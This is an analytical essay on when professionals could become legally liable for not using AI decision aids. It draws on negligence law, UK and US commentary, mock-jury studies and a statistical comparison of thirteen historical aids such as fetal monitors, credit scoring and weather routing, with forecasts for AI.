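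The problem is harder when nobody has checked whether the AI does worse for some group of patients. Under a duty based on average accuracy, doctors would defer to it for everybody, and the better total would hide the 20 extra missed cancers. A patient among those 20 would be unlikely to win a lawsuit, because her doctor had met the standard of care. Berz's conditions require an institution to look for such groups before any duty arises, though it may fail to find them.

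Waiting for the institution also harms patients, because doctors working without the system miss 90 more cancers among most patients than they would with it. Berz objects to sacrificing the few for the many, but delay harms some of the many, and she says little in her article about how long an endorsing body may take. Publishing results for each group early would best address both worries. Hand's formula also supports this, since it depends on the probability of harm to the individual patient.

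### The UK Legal Statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by Vos that promotes English law for technology business, published a Legal Statement on *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Six barristers drafted it and concluded that existing negligence law can deal with AI and can penalise professionals both for using AI badly and for failing to use it.

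Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes passages that treat AI as a tool like any other. Under them, the test for negligence is whether a reasonable colleague of similar seniority and specialism ought to have used AI in the same situation. The answer depends on any guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent colleagues do.

They give three examples, which Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out:

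- a radiologist who does without a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost;
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among so many similar transactions that people could not check them individually;
- a solicitor in the main business courts who does not advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a large volume of documents.

The solicitor's position is the clearest, because court rules have required parties to consider such software since 2019. Even then, the solicitor's fault is failing to raise the option, and a client who has been advised can still refuse it.

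The radiologist would probably win today. The law firm Clyde & Co expects the usual English test to remain central (*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026), so she would not be negligent if a responsible body of radiologists also works without the system and can defend that choice logically. In breast screening, the choice is easy to defend while the health service is still running its own trial, but it will become harder to defend if the trial succeeds. Radiologists rarely buy their own software, so the more natural defendant is the hospital, which owes patients a duty of care that it cannot pass on to a supplier.

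The Statement is not legally binding, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes. It may still carry weight, since the Taskforce reports that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The Statement describes a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output as "likely" to be negligent, but describes failing to use AI only as a possible breach.

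### Proving that the AI would have helped

A patient who proves that her doctor should have used AI must still prove that using it would have changed the outcome. In the invented example, doctors miss 180 cancers among most patients and the AI misses 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI would catch 162 of the 180 cancers that doctors miss, and a patient could easily show that it would probably have caught hers. But both may miss the same faint tumours. If doctors also miss every cancer that the AI misses, the AI would catch only 90 of the 180, which is not enough because a claimant must show a probability of more than half.

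For a scan, the best way to show what the AI would have advised is to run it on the stored image. This works only if the hospital or the developer has kept the version that was available at the time. A chatbot's advice is harder to reconstruct, because it depends on how the doctor would have worded the question. Clyde & Co warns that claims may fail for this reason. The firm advises doctors who use AI to record what they asked and how they applied the answer to the patient.

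Berz thinks missing records could count against whoever should have kept them. English judges have drawn such conclusions, for example when an employer had not made the noise measurements the law required. This helps patients whose doctors used AI, since the system should have produced a log, but does little for those whose doctors never used it.

### Mock juries

Juries hear most American malpractice trials, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge a doctor who disagrees with AI. In the main experiment, published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist who was being sued after missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants) on a scan.

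The researchers varied what participants learned about AI. In one version there was no AI. In another the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in a third the AI had found it. Two more versions repeated these two results and added how often the AI made that kind of mistake.

Without any AI, a little over half of participants sided with the patient over the missed brain bleed, and about two-thirds did over the missed cancer. When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, the shares were 72.9 per cent for the bleed and 78.7 per cent for the cancer. It made little difference if the AI had also missed the abnormality. Participants blamed the radiologist less when they knew the AI's error rate, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports, though the effect was much clearer for the bleed than for the cancer.

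The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, yet participants judged her more harshly when she had overridden a correct AI warning than when she had no AI. Bernstein points this out in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The finding is evidence of pressure on radiologists to follow AI, but not of pressure on hospitals to buy it. A hospital worried only about lawsuits might decide it was safer without the software.

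In a second experiment, published in 2026, 282 people read about the same brain bleed, but this time the AI always found it. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in her duty if she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had analysed it, compared with 53 per cent if she first read it without the AI and then looked again with its result. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how this work builds on the earlier study.

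Participants therefore seem to care whether a doctor formed her own view and then took the AI seriously, which is closer to a duty to consult the AI than a duty to follow it. But reading every scan twice takes time, and hospitals buy such software partly to save radiologists' time, so they may be least willing to pay for the practice that is legally safest.

These experiments are weak evidence of how often a real claim would succeed. The participants read a short summary, heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with one another. A real jury would also have to decide whether the mistake caused the harm. Most claims settle before trial, and in England a judge normally decides clinical negligence cases without a jury. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would protect a radiologist when both the radiologist and the AI miss the abnormality.

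The cases also leave out successful overrides, because when a doctor ignores a false alarm, the patient is unharmed and nobody sues. Juries would see only the times when the AI was right, and might come to think that it nearly always is. Telling participants the error rate corrects some of this, but in a real trial both sides would argue about which error rate applied.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong

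It would be hard to impose a duty to follow AI on doctors who are also liable for its mistakes. Vos told professional negligence barristers, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, that doctors with a tool that helps to diagnose skin cancer may be as liable for using it wrongly as for not using it. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, wants the law reformed because a doctor could be liable for an AI tool's error, according to JMW Solicitors' *AI in the NHS*.

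Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about treatment, and the AI is right in 70 per cent of such disagreements (these figures are also invented). If courts were as likely to blame her for wrongly following the AI as for wrongly overriding it, she should follow it. But suppose the AI's advice is unusual, and a court would hold her liable 60 per cent of the time for wrongly following it but only 20 per cent of the time for wrongly keeping to normal treatment. She then has an 18 per cent chance of liability if she follows the AI and a 14 per cent chance if she overrides it, so overriding it is legally safer even though the AI is right more often.

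Refusing AI advice is legally riskier than following it when the AI warns of something and the usual response is to check. The mock juries punished radiologists who dismissed a correct warning, and an unnecessary second scan seldom leads to a lawsuit. Refusing advice to investigate further will therefore probably become risky well before refusing advice to do less or to do something unfamiliar. Fear of lawsuits has had a similar effect on the use of fetal monitors.

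An injured patient may also have nobody to sue. Clyde & Co explains that if a doctor reasonably relied on AI that turned out to be wrong, the claim against her fails. The patient could sue the developer, but British product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software on its own. It may cover a scanner with AI built in but not a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the definition of a product. In *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (January 2026), the Royal College of Radiologists asked for a national deliberation on liability.

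The American Medical Association wants doctors protected from liability, which is in its members' interest. Since 2019, its policy has been that developers of systems that diagnose on their own should accept liability for the systems' failures and insure against them. The association also holds that anyone who makes AI compulsory in a way that stops doctors from reducing its risks should bear the liability. An insurer or hospital that ordered doctors to obey AI would then have to pay for any resulting harm, which would make such orders less attractive.

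How a liability shield would affect a duty to follow AI advice depends on whom it covers. A law that shielded only doctors who followed an approved system would make overriding it the only risky choice, and so push them to obey even when they had good reason to doubt the advice. If the law also covered doctors who overrode the system and recorded their reasons, the pressure would be much weaker, but injured patients would also have a much smaller chance of compensation. Maine's shield for doctors who followed guidelines was hardly used in the 1990s, so a new one might also change behaviour less than its supporters hope.

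## What the intervals show when they are put together

Thirteen of the decision aids have a datable first use, and for ten of them someone eventually faced consequences for refusing. The waits ranged from two years for the federal sentencing guidelines to 37 for credit scoring. In the table, each wait starts in the year beside the aid's name, and a plus sign marks a wait still running in 2026.

| Aid | Enforcer | Years to expected use | Years to penalised refusal | Duty | Hastened by | Slowed or reversed by |
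|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather routing on chartered ships, 1958 | Charterers | 36 | 36 | Follow, unless unsafe | Charterers paying for lost days | Masters' authority over safety |
| Credit scoring, 1958 | Loan buyers | 37 | 37 | Consult | Two dominant buyers | Mortgage lenders' doubts |
| Fetal monitoring, 1969 | Courts | 12 | 12 | Have and consult | Doctors' enthusiasm | Weaker guidance, but no change in practice |
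| Heart-risk equations, about 1975 | Health service, as payer | 26 | 34 | Consult | Payments to practices | Disputed equations |
| Pulse oximeters, 1981 | Profession | 8 | 9 | Have and consult | Malpractice costs | Wish for consensus |
| Satellite navigation on ships, about 1987 | Regulators | 13 | 15 | Have | No other system covering the oceans | Degraded civilian signal |
| Collision alerts, 1987 | Regulators | 0 to carry, 16 to follow | 6 for not carrying | Have, then follow | Fatal collisions | Controllers' authority |
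| Sentencing guidelines, 1987 | Congress and appeals courts | 0 | 2 | Follow | A statute | Reversed in 2005 |
| Satellite navigation on roads, 1990 | None | Not yet | 36+ | None | Cheap smartphones | Nobody gains by insisting |
| Ottawa ankle rules, 1992 | None | 24, in England | 34+ | None enforced | Good trials | Fear of lawsuits over missed fractures |
| Satellite navigation in American aircraft, 1993 | Regulator | 17 | 27 | Have | Controllers' need to see aircraft | Long notice period |
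| MELD liver score, 2000 | Transplant network | 2 | 5 | Follow | One body running the waiting list | Nothing major |
| Canadian CT head rule, 2001 | None | 2, in England | 25+ | None enforced | National guideline | Scanners within easy reach |

Several of these figures are approximate. The heart-risk equations date from the 1970s, so I used 1975 as a midpoint, which gives 26 years to an American guideline and 34 to British payments. The tug radios and the eye-pressure test are missing because it is uncertain when people first used them routinely. AI tools are missing because the older aids are meant to help predict how long AI will take to become obligatory.

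In seven of the ten finished cases, the penalty came within three years of when use became expected. This is less informative than it looks, because for weather routing, credit scoring and fetal monitoring, the penalty or the threat of one was the earliest clear sign that anyone expected the aid's use. Where only a guideline sets the expectation, a penalty may never follow. England's guidelines have included the CT head rule for 23 years, and no doctor is known to have been penalized for ignoring it.

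### Where the clock starts

Credit scoring took 37 years to become obligatory, or six if we count from the general-purpose score of 1989. There is a good argument for counting from 1989, since loan buyers could not have asked thousands of lenders for a common score during the 31 years before one existed.

But that is clear only in hindsight. Somebody watching department stores use scorecards in 1970 could not have known that mortgage buyers would be the ones to make scoring obligatory, or that they would need a different product. Anyone predicting the future of a new aid is in the same position, which is a reason to count from first use even though that makes the interval longer.

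The intervals for fetal monitoring, collision alerts and satellite navigation on ships also depend on the choice of start date. For collision alerts, the wait before they became obligatory is either six years or 37.

The end date of a wait can also change. *Charterer's voyage instructions*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1985 New York arbitration over a ship called the Andros Mentor. Her master rejected the advice of the charterer's routing service and took a route about 688 miles longer, which a service hired by the owner had recommended. The charterer deducted hire for the extra time. The table uses 1994, the year of the Hill Harmony's voyages, because the House of Lords upheld the deduction in the Hill Harmony case. Using the New York case instead would shorten the wait for weather routing from 36 years to at most 27.

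### Waits that have not ended

The Ottawa ankle rules have gone 34 years without becoming obligatory, so their interval is censored. The full wait might be 35 years or 100, or the rules might never become obligatory.

The ankle rules have gone 34 years without becoming obligatory. Counting this as a finished wait would be wrong because no duty has arisen, but leaving the rules out would ignore 34 years in which one could have. The ten finished waits average 18 years. The three unfinished ones, for the ankle rules, the head rule and road navigation, have already lasted longer than that, so averaging only the finished waits makes it look as if aids become obligatory faster than they do.

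### A yearly rate

The simplest estimate that uses both kinds of case divides the number of aids that became obligatory by the total years at risk. A year at risk is one in which people were using an aid and could still refuse it without penalty. The ten finished waits add up to 183 years and the three unfinished ones to 95, so:

yearly rate = 10 ÷ (183 + 95) = 10 ÷ 278 = 0.036

If the chance is the same every year, the chance that an aid becomes obligatory within t years is:

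chance = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

Here e is about 2.718. For ten years, the rate times t is 0.36, and e^(−0.36) is 0.70, so the chance that an optional aid becomes obligatory is 30 per cent. The formula compounds the yearly rate. At this rate, about 96.5 per cent of the aids that are optional in January are still optional in December, and 0.965 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.70. The chance is 16 per cent within five years and 51 per cent within twenty.

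Excluding the three censored cases would raise the rate to 10 ÷ 183, or 0.055 a year, and the ten-year chance from 30 to 42 per cent.

The assumption of a constant chance is crude, since an air crash can change the rules in months, but it fits the thirteen aids tolerably well. Four of them (31 per cent) became obligatory within ten years, and six (46 per cent) within twenty. This fit does not independently confirm the assumption, because the rate came from the same thirteen aids.

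The choice of starting dates affects the pooled result less than it affects the result for any single aid. Using the later start for credit scoring (1989) and ships (1995) raises the ten-year chance to 34 per cent. Using the earliest start for fetal monitors, oximeters and collision alerts lowers it to 26 per cent. Leaving out the American aircraft rule, which concerns broadcasting a position, gives 27 per cent.

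### By duty and by enforcer

Anyone who must follow an aid must also look at it, and anyone who must look at it needs to have it. But people may be required to have an aid, or to look at it, for a long time without being required to follow it. Oximeters became compulsory equipment by 1990, and no rule yet obliges an anaesthetist to follow the reading. In all, oximeters have gone 45 years without a duty to follow.

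| Duty | Aids that reached it | Years at risk | Yearly rate | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least to have | 10 | 278 | 3.6% | 30% |
| At least to consult | 8 | 318 | 2.5% | 22% |
| To follow | 4 | 447 | 0.9% | 9% |

The four aids in the last row are weather routing, MELD, collision alerts and the sentencing guidelines. The wait for collision alerts ends with the international rule of 2003 because the date of the first penalty is uncertain. The four waits average only 15 years, which alone would give a 49 per cent chance of a duty to follow within ten years. Including the other nine aids, which nobody has to follow, lowers the estimate to 9 per cent.

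For enforcers, the same 278 years serve for every kind, because until an aid became obligatory any of them might have acted.

| Enforcer | Aids made obligatory | Yearly rate | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and legislatures | 5 | 1.8% | 16% |
| Buyers and contract partners | 3 | 1.1% | 10% |
| Courts | 1 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Professions | 1 | 0.4% | 4% |

The chances add up to slightly more than 30 per cent because each is calculated without allowing for another enforcer acting first. They are rough, and the last two rows rest on a single case each. The assumption behind them is also generous, since no loan buyer or charterer makes drivers follow a satnav.

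The courts' ten-year chance of 4 per cent is probably too low, because malpractice claims usually settle in private and the pool omits two cases that judges decided, the tug radios and the eye-pressure test. Adding both, with an assumed wait of ten years each, would raise the chance to 10 per cent.

### How far to trust the rates

With only ten events, the usual 95 per cent range for the ten-year chance would be about 16 to 48 per cent, even if the aids were a random sample. For a duty to follow, the range is about 2 to 20 per cent.

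These cases are not a random sample. Lawyers remember the Hill Harmony because the owners lost, while a checklist that a few hospitals tried and dropped rarely gets a written history. The bispectral index monitor, which estimates from brain signals how deeply a patient is anaesthetised, may be one of the missing cases. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports that half of American operating rooms used it by 2007 to guard against patients waking during surgery. A large randomised study in 2008 then found it no better than standardised monitoring. The monitor spread through the same operating rooms as the oximeter but does not seem to have become compulsory.

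If for every aid in the table there is one forgotten aid that people used for 20 years without any duty arising, that adds 260 years at risk and no transitions. The rate then falls to 1.9 per cent, and the ten-year chance to 17 per cent. The true number of forgotten aids is unknown, but there are surely some, so the 30 per cent estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

The causes also overlap. Each of the four aids that became obligatory within ten years had one national body that could bind everybody, but they had other advantages too. For example, collisions and oxygen failures kill suddenly and visibly, and MELD and the sentencing guidelines were backed by law from the start. Ten finished cases are too few to separate these influences.

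Nearly all the enforcers are American or British, apart from the international bodies for shipping and aviation, so the table may overstate some intervals. For example, if a German or Japanese court has penalised a doctor for ignoring the ankle rules, that wait ended earlier than the table shows.

### The seventeen-year figure

Medical researchers often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach practice, which seems close to the 19 years it would take for half of the aids to become obligatory at the pooled rate. The 17-year figure comes from a 2000 article by Balas and Boren. In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) looked at 135 recent articles that cited it and found that 77 repeated the figure.

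Balas and Boren arrived at 17 years by combining studies of different stages. Their own analysis covered nine clinical practices, whose use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year after a landmark study. At that rate, use reaches 50 per cent in 15.6 years. They assigned 6.3 of those years to getting the evidence into reviews and textbooks and 9.3 to changing practice. The 15.6 figure is 50 divided by 3.2, so it assumes steady growth from zero, but new methods usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

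Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. Some began at a drug's discovery and others at ethical approval, and only one ended with use in practice. Balas and Boren reached their 17 years by adding up stages, one of which was estimated at 6 to 13 years. Using that whole range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Morris and colleagues were also suspicious that several studies measuring different things reached the same answer. They suggested that records and memories don't go back far enough to cover the longest delays, which is another form of censoring and would cap the averages.

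A newer estimate avoids some of these faults. *So what?*, a review of the field, describes a study by Khan and colleagues of five cancer control practices, which took from 13 years (doctors' advice to quit smoking) to 21 (mammography) and averaged 15. But all five succeeded. *Barriers and enablers to general practitioner referral of older adults* repeats an estimate that 50 to 80 per cent of proposed evidence-based practices never reach the clinic, and adds that the 17-year figure describes only those that do.

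*Supporting translation of research evidence into practice* reports that doctors took up only 14 per cent of clinical research within 17 years. By the formula above, that is a rate of about 0.9 per cent a year, a quarter of the pooled rate, and it measures only adoption, which usually has to come before obligation. Part of the gap arises because the 17 years are counted from the research, while the intervals for decision aids are counted from when somebody is using them. The rest suggests how heavily the sample of thirteen aids is weighted towards successful ones.

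### Are newer aids faster?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies, in 139 countries, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for mechanised spindles, 51 for the telephone and two for 4G mobile networks.

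These lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, not when most people use it or when anyone has to use it. The economists infer the arrival date from the shape of the technology's later growth, and their estimates were plausible and precise for only 57 per cent of country-technology pairs. The only technologies in the data invented after 1990 are mobile phone networks, while solar power, invented in 1954, took 56 years to arrive and electric cars took 37.

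Some of the acceleration may also be an illusion, because the data end in 2023. A technology invented in 2009 can show a lag of at most 14 years, and countries that adopt it after 2023 have no recorded lag.

That illusion of a speed-up is large for the decision aids. Of the ten finished waits, the four that began before 1980 average 30 years and the six that began later average 11. But all three unfinished waits also began after 1980, and they total 95 years so far. When those years are included, the later aids became obligatory at a rate of 3.8 per cent a year, against 3.4 per cent for the earlier ones, and there are too few cases for that difference to mean anything.

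### Practices that outlive their evidence

Obligations can also end, and research on abandoned medical practices gives some idea of how often evidence turns against established ones. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) covered ten years of articles in one leading medical journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40 per cent) found it no better than a lesser treatment, and 138 confirmed it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 such reversals among 3,017 trials. About 1,640 of those trials tested established practices, and roughly 24 per cent of these went against the practice.

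Neither share applies to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test the practices they doubt. Few of the reversals concern decision aids. Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed nine of the 396 as treatment algorithms and six as diagnostic instruments.

Doctors are slow to abandon a practice when evidence turns against it. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) tracked how often intensive-care patients' blood sugar was held within a narrow, low range. One trial had suggested that this helped, and a later, more rigorous one showed harm. After the favourable trial, the share of patients under tight control rose by 1.7 per cent a quarter, as ACP (2015) reports. After the unfavourable one, the share did not change. Cases of dangerously low blood sugar fell immediately, by 22 per cent in a quarter, so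 doctors seem to have become more careful without giving up the target.

Surgeons responded more to trials published in 2018 on an operation for shoulder pain. *The relationship between publication of high-quality evidence and changes in the volume* covered hospitals in five countries and found that the trend in operations turned down by about 2 per cent a month, which would cut their number by about a third over two years. The hospitals varied widely, and other procedures became more common at a similar pace.

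Publishing evidence is rarely enough by itself to change practice. A doctor interviewed for *The physician's experience of changing clinical practice* said, "It's easier to introduce something new than to take out something old." *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 109 papers on giving up practices and found that active efforts to change behaviour were the most likely to work. Only two of the papers dealt with preventing a practice from returning.

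Obligations to use decision aids have been reversed even less often. Excluding the heart-risk payments, whose later history is uncertain, nine aids have been obligatory for a combined 244 years. Only the sentencing guidelines lost a duty outright. One reversal in 244 years is 0.4 per cent a year, or a 4 per cent chance of reversal within ten years.

Weather routing may count as a partial reversal. After the Hill Harmony ruling, the shipping association BIMCO wrote its *Weather Routeing Clause for Time Charter Parties 2006* (2006), a standard term that binds only parties who put it in their contracts. Under the clause, the master must report to the charterer's routing service as the service requires, but he does not have to follow its information. The charterer can still order a particular route, and the master may leave it if he reasonably thinks it unsafe. If weather routing counts as a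 reversal, the ten-year chance of reversal rises to about 9 per cent.

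## How AI differs from the earlier aids, and how long the change may take

Judging by the thirteen earlier aids, an optional decision aid has about a 30 per cent chance of becoming obligatory within ten years. The true figure is probably lower, because few people write histories of aids that failed. AI has spread faster than most of those aids and costs its users less. But its makers replace it every few months, and millions of people rely on the same few systems.

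### How fast AI is spreading

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text or images on request. Nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years and the personal computer after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose surveys produced the AI figures, counted from each technology's first mass-market product. That method makes AI's adoption look a little faster by comparison, because people could use ChatGPT on computers and phones they already owned. The researchers attribute AI's faster spread at home to portability and cost, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*.

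Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that by May 2026, 62 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and 45 per cent of workers used it in their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog uses a stricter measure, the share of workers who had used it for work in the past week, which rose from 28.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, more than half of American workers will use it for work in any given week by early 2028.

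Other measures are lower. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, reports that only a quarter of users say they use generative AI daily, and that one of three surveys shows its use at work falling. Executives in seven countries expected the share of firms using AI to rise by only 4 percentage points over the next three years.

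Fast adoption should make AI obligatory sooner, especially where courts or professions enforce the obligation, because they look at common practice. It matters less to regulators and buyers. Freddie Mac asked for credit scores when few mortgage lenders used them, and nobody has required drivers to use satnavs, although most do.

### One tool, thousands of decisions

Earlier aids mostly advised on one decision each, such as whether to X-ray an ankle, but the same chatbot can advise a doctor on drug doses and a lawyer on leases. Bick and colleagues asked workers which of up to ten tasks typical of their job they did, and which they did with generative AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used it for something. Use was highest for reading documents for technical information, at 61 per cent, and nobody reported using it to collect specimens from patients.

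Negligence law usually examines one decision at a time. If most lawyers use AI to summarise documents, that is little evidence that a careful lawyer would use it to check a lease. Each decision needs its own evidence and custom, so a duty to use AI for any particular decision won't arise sooner because AI has many uses. Those many uses do create more chances for a first duty to arise somewhere.

Suppose AI advises on ten kinds of decision, and its use in each has the historical 3.6 per cent chance per year of becoming obligatory. Within five years, the chance is about 17 per cent for any one kind of decision, but more than 80 per cent for at least one of the ten. The decisions aren't independent, since a single scandal or statute could hold back all ten, so the second figure is too high.

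Using AI for one more decision also takes little effort. In the survey, people who used AI for some tasks were more likely to use it for others, perhaps because they had to learn it only once. Under Hand's formula, the remaining burden is mostly the time spent checking answers and dealing with false alarms. But Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may limit use in care and safety work. If so, fear of being sued delays the customary use that would otherwise make AI obligatory there.

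### Models that change before the trial ends

The Swedish mammography trial screened its first women in April 2021 and reported its final results in 2026. A company that released a new chatbot every six months would release about ten versions in that time. If a trial that long tested the first version, doctors who read the results could no longer use it, and a lawyer defending a doctor who had ignored the newest version could fairly say that nobody had tested it.

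Medical regulation adds to the difficulty because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for specific uses, whereas a chatbot answers almost any question. Device rules also did not allow continuous updating, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA have authorized a medical device that incorporates LLM-based functionality*, though regulators were working on ways for makers to agree changes with them in advance.

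Obligations can survive a change of version if they are worded well. The transplant network has changed the MELD formula twice, and hospitals still had to use it each time. The British health service paid doctors for using any approved heart-risk tool. A professional body could likewise require "an approved system" and test each new version on a fixed set of past cases. That would show whether the new version was accurate, but not whether doctors made better decisions with it, and in the GPT-4 trial their decisions hardly improved.

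Version changes should therefore delay a duty to follow AI more than a duty to consult it. A duty to follow AI depends on its advice being right, whereas an old trial is still some evidence that a newer system is worth consulting.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose, using invented figures, that two radiologists each examine the mammograms of 1,000 women who have breast cancer. If each radiologist misses 20 per cent of the cancers, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the cancer in only 40 women. If both instead defer to a program that misses 10 per cent, they will miss it in 100 women, even though the program misses fewer cancers than either radiologist alone.

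Real radiologists find the same faint tumours difficult, so the gap would be smaller. Even so, replacing many imperfect judges with one better judge can make the overall result worse. Asking a second chatbot trained on similar material may not help much. But a developer who finds a shared mistake can correct it for every hospital at once, which nobody can do for thousands of careless ankle examinations.

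Shared errors are a reason to require doctors to consult AI rather than follow it, especially if they form their own view first. They also make reversals more likely than with the earlier aids. The old kidney equation delayed thousands of patients before the transplant network banned its race term, and AI systems could spread a comparable error much faster.

### Patients and clients who ask the same question

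A ship's passenger in 1994 could not look up the routing company's advice, but a patient can now enter her symptoms into the same chatbot her doctor uses. Nearly six in ten Americans research health concerns with AI before seeing a clinician, according to a Gallup poll cited in MDLIVE's *The new first opinion* (2026). MDLIVE sells online medical care, and the figure may cover only people who use AI for health questions.

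Some doctors encourage patients to use AI. Dr Khullar, whom Tradeoffs interviewed for *Should I trust AI to diagnose me?* (2025), uses it after reaching a diagnosis to check for anything he has missed, and suggests that patients use it to prepare questions for their visits. If a patient brings in an AI printout that mentions a blood clot, and the doctor dismisses it without an examination, the printout becomes evidence of what the AI advised that day, which is otherwise hard to prove. Even with no duty to use AI, the doctor might lose a lawsuit for ignoring a specific and serious possibility that the patient had raised.

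Clients can press lawyers to use AI by disputing their bills. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in Manhattan, told a bar association panel in January 2026 that clients might contest fees for thousands of hours of work that an AI tool could have done in 30 seconds (Vilensky, 2026, *NY Federal Judge Questions if Avoiding AI Could Be Malpractice*). A client who refuses to pay penalises the lawyer without having to prove an injury or call expert witnesses. A duty to consult AI should therefore arise sooner, especially in legal work billed by the hour.

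### What people have predicted

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, said at a London conference on 16 April 2026 that anyone who does not ask one or more of the leading AI models for a second opinion on something serious is "bordering on committing malpractice" (*Not Using Frontier AI Models As A Second Opinion Borders On Malpractice*, 2026). He applied this to patients as well as doctors, so he can't have meant malpractice in the legal sense. He accepted that a doctor might check the AI and reject its answer, so his rule is only a duty to consult. He also has a financial interest, since he co-founded the company Manas AI, as Founded notes.

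Sreedhar Potarazu replied in The American Bazaar that medicine normally waits for proof, then adopts a technology, and only then makes it standard. He cited a study in which the medical chatbot OpenEvidence got only 34 to 40 per cent of difficult specialist cases right. Applying Hand's formula would require doctors' results on the same cases, which he does not give. Medicine also has not reliably followed his sequence. Teaching hospitals adopted fetal monitors, and anaesthetists adopted oximeters, before the first randomised trials had results.

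Legal and economic experts have mostly avoided predicting when AI will become part of the standard of care. The economist Anton Korinek told Bloomberg Tax that AI was on its way to becoming a professional standard of care, but that this first required consensus, clear evidence that AI was superior, and professional guidelines (*Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, 2025). The law professor David Simon expects AI to reshape the standard "gradually, in fits and starts", at different speeds in different specialties (Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability*, 2025). He doubts that courts will treat whatever an AI recommends as the standard of care (second Medical Economics interview, 2025). Sara Gerke, another law professor, thinks jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice even where it departs from usual practice (Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice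 law*, 2025).

Korinek's conditions describe how a careful profession would behave. Courts have sometimes acted when those conditions were not met, as the Oklahoma jury did over fetal monitoring. Simon's prediction fits the histories better, since the wait before an aid became obligatory ranged from two to 37 years.

Furman thought there might "come a point" when a lawyer who did not use AI would be committing malpractice. Semafor's *New York judge flips the AI malpractice debate* (2026) put that point several years away. So far, Richard Anderson, who runs America's largest physician-owned malpractice insurer, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

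In 2017 the radiologists Michael Recht and Nick Bryan raised the possibility that within ten years no radiologist would look at a scan before a machine had analysed it, as Radiology Business reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. In 2025 only 58 per cent of British radiology departments used AI to point out features on any of their scans. Radiology is moving in the direction Recht and Bryan described, but more slowly.

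### A betting market and the historical rates

In late 2025, the question *Doctor malpractice for not using LLMs by 2030?* on the forecasting site Manifold gave a 26 per cent chance that someone would successfully sue a medical professional before 2030 for ignoring or refusing to use AI. Related questions gave 11 per cent by 2028 and 34 per cent by 2035. Only about six people had traded on the main question, and they used play money.

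These figures imply a chance of about 7.5 per cent a year until 2030 and then about 2 per cent a year until 2035. This drop is odd, because AI will presumably be better and more widely used in 2033 than in 2028.

Manifold's question covers every kind of medical decision, so the courts' historical rate for a single aid, about 0.4 per cent a year, is too low a benchmark. Ten kinds of decision at that rate would give a 13 per cent chance over four years, which is half of Manifold's figure.

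Lawsuits are also slow. The rulings on the tugs, the eye-pressure test and the Hill Harmony came three to seven years after the events. A contested ruling before 2030 would therefore probably have to concern treatment patients have already received or will receive in the next year or so. The chance of such a ruling seems closer to about 10 per cent than 26 per cent.

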